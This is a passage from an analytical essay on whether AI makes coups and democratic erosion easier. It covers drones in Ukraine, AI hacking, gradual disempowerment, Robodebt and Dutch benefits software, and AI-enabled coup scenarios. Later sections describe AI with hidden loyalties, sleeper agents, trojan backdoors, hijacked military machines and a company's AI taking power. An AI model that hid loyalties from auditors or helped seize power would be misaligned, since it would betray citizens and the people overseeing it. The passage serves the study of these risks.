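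Machines can sometimes make people surrender. In 2026 President Volodymyr Zelenskyy announced that drones and ground robots had captured a Russian position without infantry, and that the Russians there had surrendered. The Decoder cautions that "unmanned" doesn't mean "autonomous", since people steered the robots by remote control in a similar operation in 2024. People also have to take charge of prisoners. A captured Russian quoted by CSIS said he had seen only drones on the battlefield, and no Ukrainian soldiers until he surrendered. A coup plotter could perhaps use machines to frighten a building's guards into walking out, but would then need people to detain them and run the building.

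A general-purpose model could supply some of the missing judgment, but it couldn't run on a small drone. The Kyiv Independent points out that consumer AI relies on distant data centers, while autonomy is most useful to a drone when it has lost contact. Connectivity might be less of a problem in a capital than at the front. If the plotters controlled the phone network, a large model in a data center could direct robots all over the city, though the robots still couldn't make arrests.

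Better robots could reduce the number of soldiers a coup needs. Brigadier General Andriy Biletskyi, who commands Ukraine's 3rd Army Corps, predicts that ground robots could cut the need for front-line infantry by up to 30% by the end of 2026 and eventually by up to 80%, the Lowy Institute reports. His corps is a leading user of the robots, and his forecast doesn't count the people who operate and repair them. But if machines made up most of a capital's garrison, a plotter who controlled them might need very few soldiers. The plotter could gain control through an ordinary command post or through loyalties secretly built into the software.

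### Would killing or frightening a few leaders be enough?

Killing a particular leader is far easier than occupying a city, and narrow AI systems can probably do it. But it doesn't give the killer any authority to fill the vacancy. Democracies have rules of succession, and most of their institutions don't depend on any one person. If a drone had killed ten members of South Korea's National Assembly, the other 290 could still have cast the 151 votes needed to end martial law.

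Assassination could help a plot in a more limited way, by removing the few commanders who would tell everyone else to resist. The plotters would still have to convince the army that they had won. Assassination would be little help in backsliding, which depends on looking lawful.

Threats might achieve more than killings. In the earlier example of an officer deciding whether to join a coup, joining a successful one was worth 1. Let *F* be the cost of having joined a failed coup, and *N* the cost that victorious plotters impose on officers who stayed neutral. An officer who cares only about these payoffs joins if the chance of success is greater than

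*F* / (1 + *F* + *N*).

With *F* = 3 and no threat, the threshold is 75%. If drones let the plotters threaten neutral officers with death, so that *N* rises to 8, it falls to 25%. If the government also has drones and threatens anyone who joins, so that *F* rises to 8 too, the threshold is 47%. That is still well below 75%, because staying out is no longer safe. The numbers are invented, but they suggest that weapons able to find individuals could make coups less stable for both sides, since each officer would have more reason to guess the winner and join early. The threats also have to be believable, since officers have less to fear from drones if they doubt that the pilots will obey.

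Existing weapons may come closest to replacing soldiers when a leader already in office attempts a coup. Such a leader may need to frighten people for only one night and in one place, which could be done by killing indiscriminately. The soldiers President Yoon sent to the Assembly hesitated. Machines set to fire at anyone climbing the wall would have fired, although shooting lawmakers could have turned the rest of the army against him.

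### What hacking could add

Software can do much more of the work of hacking than of occupying a building, and it got much better at hacking in 2026. Anthropic considered its model Claude Mythos too dangerous for public release because it could find unknown software flaws and exploit them with little human help. The UK's AI Security Institute tested Mythos and found that it could also carry out multi-stage attacks. Other developers' models have been finding flaws too. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports that more than 100,000 software flaws had been recorded in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025, and that the security firm VulnCheck credits most of the increase to AI. Attackers exploit only about 1.4% of recorded flaws, but that share has stayed roughly constant, which implies that the number of exploited flaws has also roughly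 doubled.

Where success is easy to check, as it is in hacking, AI can simply make a great many attempts. Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, written at Los Alamos National Laboratory, estimate that AI can generate and test a thousand new algorithms for a hard mathematical problem in minutes for a few hundred dollars. A team of human experts might spend about a million dollars developing one promising long shot. If each attempt has a probability *q* of working, the chance that at least one of *n* independent attempts works is

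1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*.

When *q* is one in a thousand, 1,000 attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success, and 5,000 give more than 99%. Coup plotters rarely get a second attempt, because those who fail are usually in prison or exile.

Hacking could still help with that one attempt. If loyal commanders couldn't reach their units for a few hours, the plotters would have more time to announce that they had won. They would also need a channel of their own that people trusted, because nobody could tell from silence alone who was winning. A power failure might distract the police or give a leader an excuse for emergency rule, though it would affect the plotters too. In Seoul, a well-timed network failure might have stopped some lawmakers from learning that they had to get to the Assembly.

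Changing an election result is harder than disrupting the election, because paper ballots and local tallies can expose a false total. An attacker might settle for creating doubt. A real break-in at an election office could give a losing incumbent grounds to ask a court to annul the vote, as a Romanian court did in 2024.

The most direct way to seize power would be to hack the weapons themselves. Once an army relies heavily on autonomous machines, an attacker could change the balance of force by disabling some and taking over others, without recruiting any soldiers. This depends on how far the army has automated. An attacker who hacked a force like Ukraine's today would still need people to change the machines' batteries.

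### Fewer conspirators

Models like Mythos could make coups more likely by reducing the number of people a plot needs. A group trying to disrupt a country's communications used to need a team of rare specialists, but now it might need only one person with access to the right model. With fewer people to recruit, there are fewer who might refuse, make a mistake or tell the police.

If each conspirator independently has a 5% chance of exposing the plot, a plot with 20 people has about a 36% chance of staying secret (0.95^20), and a plot with five has a 77% chance. AI hacking could replace the technicians in a plot, but not the officers whose units have to move. If five of the 20 people were technicians and the other 15 were officers, replacing the technicians would raise the chance of secrecy from 36% to only 46%. AI hacking would therefore help most in plots that need only disruption, and least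 in those that have to hold buildings.

Generous and colleagues agree that AI lowers the talent, money and time needed to create a serious threat, but they wrote in November 2025 that it did not yet appear to let small groups seriously threaten the survival of society or the nation. Mythos came later, and a coup doesn't have to threaten a nation's survival. It may be enough to confuse the government for one night when it is already weak.

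Defenders can use the same tools. To give them a head start over attackers, Anthropic's Project Glasswing let selected organizations, including Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase, use Mythos to find and repair flaws in important software. One repair can protect everyone who uses a program, so the project could help parliaments and election offices that have never dealt with Anthropic.

So far, finding software flaws has been much quicker than fixing them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that VulnCheck reviewed Anthropic's public list of flaws found by AI and counted 217 marked as fixed and another 4,866 reported to the software's maintainers. That means about 4% were fixed, though the list may be missing some repairs. The head start is also temporary. Generous and colleagues note that openly available models are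 not far behind the leading companies' and that safeguards on models are easy to get around.

In a coup, some of the people responsible for defending government systems may be among the plotters. A president or intelligence chief who turns against the constitution already has lawful access to many of those systems and may command the agency that is supposed to protect the rest. Better security does little to stop someone who can order an administrator to shut off a network, although the administrator can still refuse. Glasswing also leaves a private company to decide which institutions get protection first. That may work while the company behaves responsibly, but plotters would have a strong reason to pressure or infiltrate it.

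### A narrow skill in a general-purpose model

The AI in an attack drone is narrow in both its abilities and its design, but Mythos belongs to a line of general-purpose models that developers trained largely to write code. Its hacking ability grew out of that wider skill, because someone who understands a large program well enough to repair it can often see how to break it.

The danger can therefore come from one skill, such as hacking, even when the system has many others, and the system does not have to be an AGI. Some of those other skills help with hacking, since an attack may involve reading documentation, writing new programs and changing a plan that has failed. Others, such as explaining a poem or discussing a medical diagnosis, add little.

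Hacking ability is hard to separate from the rest of a coding model. A developer that tried to remove it would risk making the model worse at finding and fixing ordinary bugs, which is much of what its customers pay for. Drone targeting is easier to separate, because a manufacturer can sell a drone's camera without the targeting software.

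## Can democracy weaken without anyone seizing power?

Coup plotters want machines because people can refuse to take part. Governments and companies also replace people with machines for ordinary reasons, such as saving money, and each replacement removes someone who could have refused. Democracy could lose much of its protection this way without any plot. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) builds a general theory on this idea. Its title refers to a slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state, which could happen without a sudden jump in AI's abilities and without AI systems conspiring to take power.

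### Why governments need their citizens

Kulveit and colleagues argue that voting is only part of what makes governments serve people. Governments also need citizens to work, pay taxes, staff offices and fight. A state that needs skilled workers has a reason to build schools, and one that needs willing soldiers has a reason to give them political rights. Autocrats need people too, at least to staff the secret police. Kulveit and colleagues think the need for an educated population with legal rights did much to turn South Korea and Taiwan into democracies.

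They expect AI to weaken this dependence, roughly as follows:

1. AI becomes cheaper or better than people at one kind of work after another. Companies that keep using people lose business, and governments that do so fear falling behind rival states.
2. Wages shrink as a share of the economy. They have stayed at around 60% of US output for over a century. As they shrink, governments get more of their revenue from AI profits and less from workers.
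3. Software and machines take over much of the work of police, soldiers, clerks and government lawyers, which leaves fewer people able to refuse an order.
4. Citizens still vote, but strikes and protests cost the government less. Politicians ask AI which laws to pass and how to write them, and neither they nor the voters can easily check the answers.
5. Companies that profit from AI spend some of the money on influencing law and public opinion, which makes the earlier changes harder to reverse.

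Kulveit and colleagues believe this could end in human extinction. The harm to democracy would come much sooner, whether or not they are right about extinction. A government that could do without most of its citizens' work would lose less by ignoring them, or by weakening the elections that let them object.

### What happened in oil states

Some governments, which political scientists call rentier states, already live on money that their citizens did not earn. Oil exporters are the usual example. Kulveit and colleagues cite these states as evidence because a ruler with oil money can buy the loyalty of the army and the rich, and can leave citizens untaxed, which gives them less reason to get involved in politics.

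Researchers have argued about this "resource curse" for decades. In 2001 the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries and found that those more dependent on oil tended to be less democratic, even after he allowed for differences such as income. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected in 2011 that other differences between countries could explain such results. They followed countries over much longer periods, in some cases from the 1800s, and found that growing oil wealth did not generally make a country less democratic. Ross and Jørgen Juel Andersen then reanalyzed Haber and Menaldo's data and found that oil had made dictatorships less likely to become democracies, but only after the 1970s, when many governments took control of their oil from foreign companies.

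So it seems to matter who collects the money. If AI companies keep most of their profits, governments may come to depend on those companies instead of becoming independent of everyone. There is also stronger evidence that oil helps dictators stay in power than that it destroys established democracies. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it still taxes its citizens heavily. Thad Dunning, another political scientist, argues that oil helped stabilize Venezuelan democracy for decades because the government could pay for social programs without taking much from the rich.

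The comparison with oil states may still understate the danger from AI. Oil money can pay soldiers and tax clerks but can't do their work, so even the richest oil state needs people who might disobey. AI could both replace tax revenue and do the work of those people.

### What partial automation would do

The theory doesn't require AGI, because thousands of separate programs could each take over one kind of work, with human managers coordinating them. Together, though, the programs would have to outcompete people in what Kulveit and colleagues call "almost all societal functions", a much broader requirement than recognizing faces or steering a drone.

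If machines took over only part of the work, how much a strike would reduce output would depend on how much jobs rely on one another. Suppose half of the people still working in each job go on strike while the machines keep running. If jobs are independent, as with shops that each serve their own customers, the country loses only what the strikers would have produced. If every job is essential, as with the stages of a production line, the slowest stage limits total output.

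| Share of work done by machines | Output lost if jobs are independent | Output lost if every job is essential |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 50% | 25% | 50% |
| 90% | 5% | 50% |
| 99% | 0.5% | 50% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% |

Real economies are somewhere between these extremes. In the last column, workers keep all their power to disrupt the economy until machines can do everything, but fewer and fewer people hold that power. If a country with 10 million workers came to need only 1 million, a strike by 500,000 could do as much damage as one by 5 million did before. The government could pay the 1 million very well and neglect everyone else, as the theory of winning coalitions predicts when a ruler needs only a few supporters. Most citizens could therefore lose their bargaining power long before machines had replaced everybody.

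Workers might not notice their position weakening at first. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues base on simulations by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, wages rise during the early stages of automation and collapse shortly before it is complete. Machines can make the remaining human tasks more valuable for a while, until too many workers compete for too few tasks. Years of rising pay would therefore be weak evidence against the theory.

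Other versions of the argument do assume AGI. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) considers what might happen if AI matched people at a wide range of cognitive tasks and humanoid robots could do physical work. Owners of capital and workers have always depended on each other, and Carvalho, an Oxford economist, thinks this would end. The rich would then have a reason to undo reforms such as public education. He calls this a "tail risk", meaning an unlikely but very bad outcome. The limits of current robots are a serious obstacle for now, since even Ukraine's ground robots need people to service them.

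### Robodebt

Automation can weaken citizens' protection against the state well before it affects their bargaining power. Australia's Robodebt scheme did so with software that barely counts as AI. From July 2015 to November 2019, the government used it to look for people it had overpaid in social security. The program took a person's income from tax records, spread it evenly over two-week periods and compared the result with what the person had reported, as the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021) explains.

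This method fails for anyone whose income varies. Someone might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lose the job and claim benefits for the other half, correctly reporting no income. The year's earnings are A$26,000, so the program assigns A$1,000 to every fortnight, and the person appears to have hidden A$13,000 while on benefits. The government demanded money back unless people could explain the discrepancy, often with old payslips.

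Through Robodebt, the Australian government claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, or roughly A$4,100 each, and collected about A$751 million. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* quotes the official inquiry's finding that the software followed rigid business rules and could do nothing else. The government had removed staff from the process so that it could pursue as many cases in a week as the department usually handled in a year, according to Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful robodebt findings laid bare*. The inquiry considered the removal of staff a key cause of the harm.

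Several institutions noticed the mistake, but for years none could stop it. An administrative tribunal repeatedly rejected income averaging as proof of a debt, and the government had legal advice that the practice was unlawful. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme found that the public was already criticizing the scheme heavily by the end of 2016. The government did not stop raising debts based solely on averaged income until November 2019, the month victims filed a class action. It later agreed to refund the money and pay A$112 million more.

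The judge who approved that settlement in 2021 saw little evidence that ministers had known the scheme was unlawful, and thought a "stuff-up" more likely than a conspiracy. Voters helped to reopen the question in 2022 by electing the Labor Party, which had promised a royal commission and then set one up, as the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* recounts. The commission's evidence led to a new legal claim that officials had knowingly or recklessly abused their powers. In the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), a different judge approved another A$475 million in compensation and wrote that the scheme's creators had acted in "contumelious disregard of individual rights". Some victims will have to wait until at least mid-2028 for their money, according to Services Australia's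 *New robodebt class action settlement*.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax office wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud between 2004 and 2019. DutchNews.nl's *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024) reports that the office made many of them repay all the childcare benefits they had ever received, sometimes because of a tiny mistake. Families lost their homes, and social workers took more than 1,600 children from affected parents.

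Software helped determine which parents were penalized. NL Times' *Government takes on €887 million debts from parents with child benefit* (2024) attributes false accusations against thousands of parents to an algorithm meant to find cheats. For years the tax office's risk-scoring program took into account whether an applicant was a Dutch citizen. But people made the policy cruel. Officials read the law as requiring full repayment, so a parent who couldn't document €100 of costs might have to return €10,000. The country's highest administrative court accepted this reading until October 2019.

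Reporting by the broadcaster RTL brought the scandal to wide attention in 2018. Members of parliament pursued it, and the government resigned in January 2021, but Prime Minister Mark Rutte's party won the election two months later. A parliamentary inquiry concluded in 2024 that the state had been "blind to people, blind to justice".

Compensating so many victims proved difficult. DutchNews.nl (2024) reports that by January 2024, 68,376 people had applied for compensation and 33,335 had passed a first check that entitled them to €30,000. But the finance ministry paid at least 20,000 parents who were not victims, despite warnings from its own officials, according to NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026). At €30,000 or more each, those payments total at least €600 million.

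Both countries remained democracies, and courts, journalists and elected politicians eventually ended both practices. The cases show governments treating people badly when those people had little money and depended on the state for some of it, but they don't show citizens losing control of a democracy. If AI left most adults poor and partly dependent on the state for money, many more people would be exposed to such treatment.

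### From fixed rules to AI officials

Robodebt's software could apply only one formula. Language models can read letters, weigh evidence and write decisions, so governments could use them for work that has always needed an official. Jackson and Woolley (2025), in *AI’s Real Dangers for Democracy*, expect these models to make automated decisions more common and harder to inspect. US authorities have begun using AI to review contracts, look for fraud and deal with people who use public services. In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, appointed a chatbot called Diella as minister for public procurement, but the president's decree made Rama responsible for Diella, so the legal authority stayed with a person. These examples show that governments are handing tasks to AI, but they give little indication of how many civil servants it has replaced.

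AI agents could do the work of whole government offices instead of making single decisions. They would need to be competent at a wide range of computer work, but they would not have to be AGI, because people could still set their tasks. A human official who receives an improper order can object, work slowly or call a journalist, while an agent that only follows instructions does none of this. A government that bought such agents only to cut costs would still remove a check on its successors. A leader who wanted loyal officials could also replace people with agents deliberately.

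Agents could also strengthen citizens. An agent that compared a Robodebt letter with a person's payslips could have spotted the error and drafted an appeal in minutes, and hundreds of thousands of appeals might have ended the scheme sooner. This would help only if the government had to answer the appeals and the agent acted in the citizen's interest. Agents would be less useful for negotiating with political opponents, because part of the point of political debate is that people sometimes change their minds when they meet the other side themselves.

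Jackson and Woolley make a similar point about politicians who might use AI to estimate what voters want. When researchers brought some 500 American voters together to discuss divisive issues, the participants' views moved closer and they became less hostile to the other party. Voters don't get that experience when a model predicts their opinions. The model may also learn from fake opinions. In 2017, years before ChatGPT, a US regulator received 22 million public comments on its plan to repeal rules on internet service. Jackson and Woolley write that about a third came from automated accounts that telecom companies had created, and another third came from a single student.

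They also fear that AI summaries will take readers and income from news organizations, whose reporters can interview witnesses when software can't. Losing those reporters would matter a great deal under automated government, because the Dutch scandal might have lasted longer without them.

Jackson and Woolley expect these harms to develop over years or decades, without runaway AI or AGI. They differ from Kulveit and colleagues mainly over how much choice people have. Jackson and Woolley regard AI as a normal technology whose effects depend on the decisions of politicians and business leaders, and they recommend slower adoption, similar to a pilot program for state employees in Pennsylvania. Kulveit and colleagues think any company or country that holds back will lose out to rivals. Competition between companies is strong, but a benefits office can keep its staff without losing customers to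 a competitor. Jackson and Woolley are therefore more convincing about public administration than about the wider economy.

### Depending on the companies that supply the AI

A government that replaces its officials with AI comes to depend on the AI's supplier instead of on those officials. Suppose a tax office dismisses its assessors and uses a company's model instead. The contract lets the minister cancel at any time, but no one is left who can do the work, so canceling would stop tax collection. This gives the company most of the bargaining power, even though the minister still has the legal authority. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (Sahoo and Shenk, 2026) describes a more extreme possibility, in which civilian authorities keep their legal powers over important computing systems but can no longer stop them. Its example is a small theoretical model, not a real case.

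Carvalho suggests that AI companies could one day cut off a country's access to their systems, the equivalent of calling a national strike. That would give a few firms the leverage that workers had lost. The firms could also become far richer. Americans earn more than $12.5 trillion a year in wages and salaries, while Amazon, Apple, Google's parent Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta had combined revenue of about $1.8 trillion in 2024. If those five companies captured about one-seventh of those wages by selling AI that does the work, their revenue would roughly double.

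This gives a supplier more power when customers can't easily leave. A government that can switch between several models, or run one on its own computers, is in a much better position than one whose records and procedures work with only one company's product. A government would be safer still if it kept enough trained staff to do essential work by hand for a while, but an office that automates to save money will be tempted to cut those staff.

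### Could people find new work, or vote for a share?

Earlier machines destroyed many jobs without making human labor worthless, because people moved into work that the machines couldn't do. Kulveit and colleagues reply that those machines took over narrow tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and left people the more complex ones. A machine that could also learn the new jobs would break the pattern. This reply is reasonable if AI becomes that broad, but it makes the theory depend heavily on breadth. As long as people are still needed for large areas of necessary work, many will keep some bargaining power.

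Another hope is that people who lose their wages will vote for a share of the profits. They would be a majority, and democracies already support many people who don't work. Pensioners supply little labor and almost no soldiers, but politicians court them because they vote. This is probably the best evidence that votes alone can give people political influence. It isn't decisive, because workers also want to protect pensioners, knowing they will probably become pensioners themselves. There is also no precedent for a democracy in which most adults live on public support.

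Kulveit and colleagues worry that redistribution would solve the economic problem but worsen the political one. Governments now need citizens' taxes, but citizens would come to need the government's payments, which an aspiring autocrat could threaten to withhold. Carvalho doubts that the rich would agree to pay at all once they no longer needed workers. Voters might reduce these risks by demanding a share of the wealth while their labor is still needed, and by taking it as company stock, which a government would find harder to cancel than a monthly payment. But they may feel little urgency if wages rise first.

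No country has gone through the whole sequence, so the evidence comes from separate parts of it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of two such scenarios, points out that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted progress in AI. The theory's political claims have gaps too. Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union needed huge numbers of workers and soldiers but gave them little political power. The governments that V-Dem found becoming more autocratic in 2025 also relied on human labor for nearly everything. Evidently, a government can need its citizens without giving them political rights. That need may still make democracy easier to keep, and researchers could look for this effect as automation spreads. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of economic output and the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes. If they are right, among otherwise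 similar democracies, those whose revenue depends least on human work should be the first to neglect their citizens.

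## Why do some analysts think a takeover needs AI that surpasses human experts?

Drones, chatbots and benefits software can all reduce the number of people a ruler depends on, but the ruler still needs some people who could refuse to help. A ruler who wanted to depend on nobody would need AI that could also do the work of the remaining engineers, planners and commanders. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes in detail how a small group, or even one person, could use such AI to seize control of a country, including an established democracy. Forethought, a research organization that studies the effects of advanced AI, published the paper in April 2025.

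### A very high standard

Davidson and colleagues consider AI that outperforms top human experts in the skills most useful for seizing power, such as weapons development, strategic planning, public administration, persuasion and hacking. Robots controlled by this AI could also replace soldiers and manual laborers. They wrote that AI would need "capabilities far beyond those we see today" to notably raise the risk of a coup.

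On this view, the AI wouldn't need all the skills of AGI, since some, such as composing music, have little to do with power. But matching capable adults, as AGI would, is not enough, because the AI would have to outdo experts such as the best weapons designers. The skills could be spread across several systems. Davidson and colleagues still expect them to appear at around the same time, because AI that could do AI research might speed up its own improvement and quickly gain the rest, a process often called an intelligence explosion.

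Some analysts chose to study AI that surpasses human experts because they think it is likely enough to prepare for and that too few people have examined it. They did not compare it with weaker AI, so they assumed rather than showed that a takeover needs AI this capable.

### How many AI workers could a company run?

Part of the reason Davidson and colleagues expect such a large effect is the number of AI workers that one company could control. They estimate it for 2030 as follows:

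1. The research group Epoch AI forecasts that the largest AI company will have computing power equal to 100 million H100s, a common AI chip. Each can do 2 × 10^15 calculations a second, and the company would use about 40% of that capacity. The total is 8 × 10^22 calculations a second, or roughly 10^23.
2. Estimates of the computation in a human brain range from 10^13 to 10^17 calculations a second.
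3. If AI did as much with each calculation as a brain does, the company could run between 10^23 / 10^17 and 10^23 / 10^13 copies, which is 1 million to 10 billion.

An AI can also work all 8,760 hours of the year, while the average American worker works about 1,800, so each copy would do the work of almost five people.

| | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of the AI | 1 million | 10 billion |
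| Human workers they equal | 5 million | 50 billion |
| Compared with the world's 20 million researchers and developers | One-quarter as many | 2,500 times as many |

Davidson and colleagues conclude that a company could put more labor into military research, hacking and strategy than the whole world does now, "by orders of magnitude". The high estimate easily supports this, but the low one does so only because most of the world's researchers work on other things. Davidson and colleagues favor the high end because they expect AI researchers to find ways to get more from each chip.

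The company could also run fewer copies at higher speed. An AI that thought ten times as fast as a person and never stopped would do 30 eight-hour days of thinking in one day. It would also have read far more than a person. Alibaba trained its Qwen2.5 models on 18 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), whereas a person processing ten tokens a second for 30 years would take in about 10 billion.

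These figures assume that AI becomes as efficient as a brain. Extra thinkers also help more with some tasks than with others. A weapons program needs materials, factories and tests, and a billion engineers would still have to wait for a test to finish. Davidson and colleagues expect robots to help with the physical work, and cite a rough estimate that the cost of running a humanoid robot could fall from $18 an hour to less than $1. They acknowledge that building robots that can match people at every task still requires significant technical progress.

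*Extreme power concentration*, by the career advice organization 80,000 Hours, starts from a similar point, noting that many people expect the leading AI projects to run millions of superintelligent systems within a decade. By comparison, no country now earns more than a quarter of the world's income, and no company earns as much as 1%.

### AI that obeys one leader

A huge AI workforce would help a plotter only if it obeyed. Davidson and colleagues worry that leaders of governments, armies and AI companies could replace their staff with AI loyal to them personally. In one scenario, an army hurries to buy robot soldiers during a crisis. The robots must obey both the law and the head of state, but nobody has specified which comes first if they conflict, so the robots sometimes carry out illegal orders.

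This could happen even if a leader had no plans for a coup, because obedient staff are useful for ordinary purposes too. It is also hard to write down what the AI should do instead. A president has real authority over an army, and in a constitutional crisis even judges may disagree about which orders are lawful. An AI would typically know less about the situation than a human officer, so a leader could deceive it more easily.

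Replacing soldiers and clerks doesn't require AI that surpasses human experts. A robot soldier has to be about as useful as a human one, and an AI clerk only has to process the forms. Together the machines must do many kinds of work, but separate systems could do it if one person controlled them all.

The people who maintain the AI systems are a bigger obstacle. Gunitsky (2026), in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, summarizes an article he wrote with the security expert Bruce Schneier for *Foreign Affairs*. They argue that a dictator who replaces officials with AI comes to depend on a few engineers whose work he can't evaluate. They call them "digital praetorians", after the guards who protected Roman emperors and sometimes replaced them. The engineers decide which threats the ruler sees, and during a revolt they could delay alerts by a few hours.

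Russia's government already makes concessions to keep technology workers. When they began leaving the country after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, it exempted them from conscription and subsidized their mortgages. It couldn't know which engineers it would need, so it tried to keep them all.

Most autocracies also can't build the best AI themselves, so they depend on foreigners. OpenAI and Oracle, for example, will operate a giant data center in Abu Dhabi that is central to the United Arab Emirates' plans. In June 2026, a US export-control order barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two most advanced models, and Anthropic shut off both models for all customers until the controls ended on June 30.

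Gunitsky assumes that AI will need engineers for the foreseeable future, although one prominent researcher told him that it would soon run itself. If that researcher is right, the ruler could dismiss the engineers too. This is probably the best reason to think a takeover needs AI that surpasses human experts, because only AI that can maintain and improve AI removes the last people who could refuse to cooperate. But rulers have always held power while depending on a few people, such as generals. Someone plotting a coup can also depend on others, and a handful of loyal engineers might be enough.

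### AI with a hidden loyalty

An army that insisted on law-abiding machines could still end up with ones that serve someone else. Davidson and colleagues think the head of an AI company would be best placed to arrange this:

1. The executive replaces the company's researchers with AI that obeys the executive.
2. The executive tells this AI to give the next generation of models a secret loyalty.
3. Each generation builds the loyalty into its successors, with few people left to check the work.
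4. Governments and armies buy the resulting systems, which behave properly until they have a chance to seize power.

Researchers have trained "sleeper agents", experimental models that hide their goals until they can act on them. Davidson and colleagues describe such deception as basic and easy to discover. Building it into a model also takes so much technical work that an executive would currently struggle to do it without staff noticing. AI that could do the research alone would remove this obstacle.

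Detection could also improve. Auditors could try huge numbers of test questions, examine what happens inside a model and search its training data for anything suspicious. They would be at a disadvantage if the company had much better AI or refused them access. Whether the loyalty stays hidden therefore depends on how far the people hiding it are ahead of the people looking for it. AI that surpasses human experts might not be enough to hide it if the auditors had equally good AI.

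A secretly loyal AI also needs a wider range of abilities in a single system than an openly obedient one. It has to do its official job, conceal its purpose and recognize an opportunity its makers may not have foreseen, and a drone's targeting software could not do all three.

A cruder alternative is a backdoor, or trojan, in which a rare signal triggers behavior that someone chose in advance. Davidson and colleagues think it may already be possible to insert one, but they don't count it as a secret loyalty because it isn't flexible. A plotter might not need flexibility. If a radio signal disabled the government's drones for one night, human accomplices could carry out the rest of the takeover, and the drones' AI could be as narrow as it is now.

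### Better AI than anyone else has

Davidson and colleagues' third concern is that a few people could have sole access to the most capable AI. High development costs might leave only one serious company, or a government might merge the leading projects. Within a project, executives or officials could keep the best model to themselves and claim that security required it.

The advantage would come from the gap in capability between the plotter and everyone else. No political party would gain much over the others if they all had the same superhuman strategist. But a party might gain a great deal if it alone had an AI that was only as good as a human expert and could run a million copies of it. One system could handle hacking and another strategy, as long as the same people controlled both.

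No company currently has this kind of lead. Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, writes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all been within a few months of one another. She thinks an intelligence explosion would make the situation much more dangerous. If one company were three months ahead when AI began to speed up research tenfold, its lead would equal 30 months of progress at the old pace.

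Forethought's *AGI and World Government* argues that the leading AI project's power over the rest of the world would depend on how fast an intelligence explosion was, how long it lasted and how little the project relied on outsiders. Nobody knows any of these, and Forethought says only that it cannot rule out an explosion extreme in all three ways. Reliance on outsiders may be the hardest obstacle to overcome, since an AI company needs chips, electricity and factories that other people own.

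### The routes to power

Davidson and colleagues describe four ways to stage a coup with military AI, then consider more conventional coups and democratic backsliding. They don't group the necessary abilities by route, but their scenarios imply roughly the following.

| Route | What the AI must be able to do | Could separate systems do it? |
|---|---|---|
| A leader gives illegal orders to obedient military robots | Do the work of soldiers | Yes, if they all obey the same person |
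| Military AI with a secret loyalty turns on the government | Conceal its loyalty from auditors, then recognize when to act | Only partly, because each disguised system must also do its official job |
| A plotter hacks the army's machines, using some and disabling others | Defeat military computer security | Yes, one system could break in while the captured machines fight |
| A company or official secretly builds a new army | Design weapons, run factories and do physical work | Yes, but together they must replace nearly everyone involved in production |
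| A leader uses AI advice for a conventional coup or backsliding | Plan strategy, find legal loopholes, persuade people and sometimes hack | Yes, with the leader combining their advice |

Secretly building an army would require the most capable AI. Anyone still needed for the work could become a whistleblower. In the scenario, a company's AI automates research and then physical labor, invents years' worth of new technology in months, and fills factories with general-purpose robots. When the government tries to break up the company, its chief executive orders the robots to make swarms of tiny drones, which neutralize key officials.

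Hacking requires much less capable AI, but it works only if the army already relies heavily on machines. The attack would be easier if one AI project had designed most of those machines, because they might share flaws. The plotter might not have to take control of them all, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions while other forces stayed out of the way.

The conventional routes don't require military AI. Davidson and colleagues imagine an army in which most officers take strategic advice from the same AI system. A few plotters hack it so that it tells everyone at once that the coup has broad support and can't be stopped. According to Singh's theory, this is the message plotters must get across. Officers would have to trust the system and the plotters would have to be able to hack it, but it would not have to outperform any expert.

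AI could also make backsliding easier in less dramatic ways. Governments often have legal powers they rarely use because they lack staff. With enough cheap AI labor, a president could investigate every opponent's taxes while leaving supporters alone. Job losses and disputes over AI could cause turmoil that makes coups and backsliding more likely, and revenue from AI could make rulers less dependent on taxpayers. AI would not have to surpass human experts to do much of this damage, so Davidson and colleagues' own examples suggest that the danger begins below the level of ability they focus on, even if the most extreme takeovers require it.

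### Rules for machines and their owners

Davidson and colleagues think early preparation could reduce the risk to very low levels. They recommend that developers train AI to obey the law and to refuse to help anyone insert secret loyalties or bypass a company's security. On the Future of Life Institute podcast, Davidson adds that AI could report suspicious activity to several powerful people, so that no single leader could suppress the warning.

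Such rules often require more general intelligence than the threat does. A drone's guidance system can hit a parliament building without any concept of a parliament, but to refuse an unlawful order, it would have to understand the order, the law and the situation. Safeguards for narrow weapons therefore have to come mainly from outside the AI. Davidson and colleagues propose dividing command so that no one person controls enough machines for a coup, and fitting a remote off-switch that doesn't depend on a neural network. More tentatively, they suggest banning autonomous weapons from firing on a country's own citizens.

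Even a very capable AI would struggle when the law was unclear. Davidson and colleagues consider three ways to settle what a rule means, and find a danger in each:

- **Ask what the authors of the rule intended.** The authors could have intentions that nobody else can see in the text.
- **Ask how a committee or court would rule.** If all AI obeyed the committee, the committee could stage a coup.
- **Let the AI judge what is reasonable.** Someone could find a loophole that the AI accepts.

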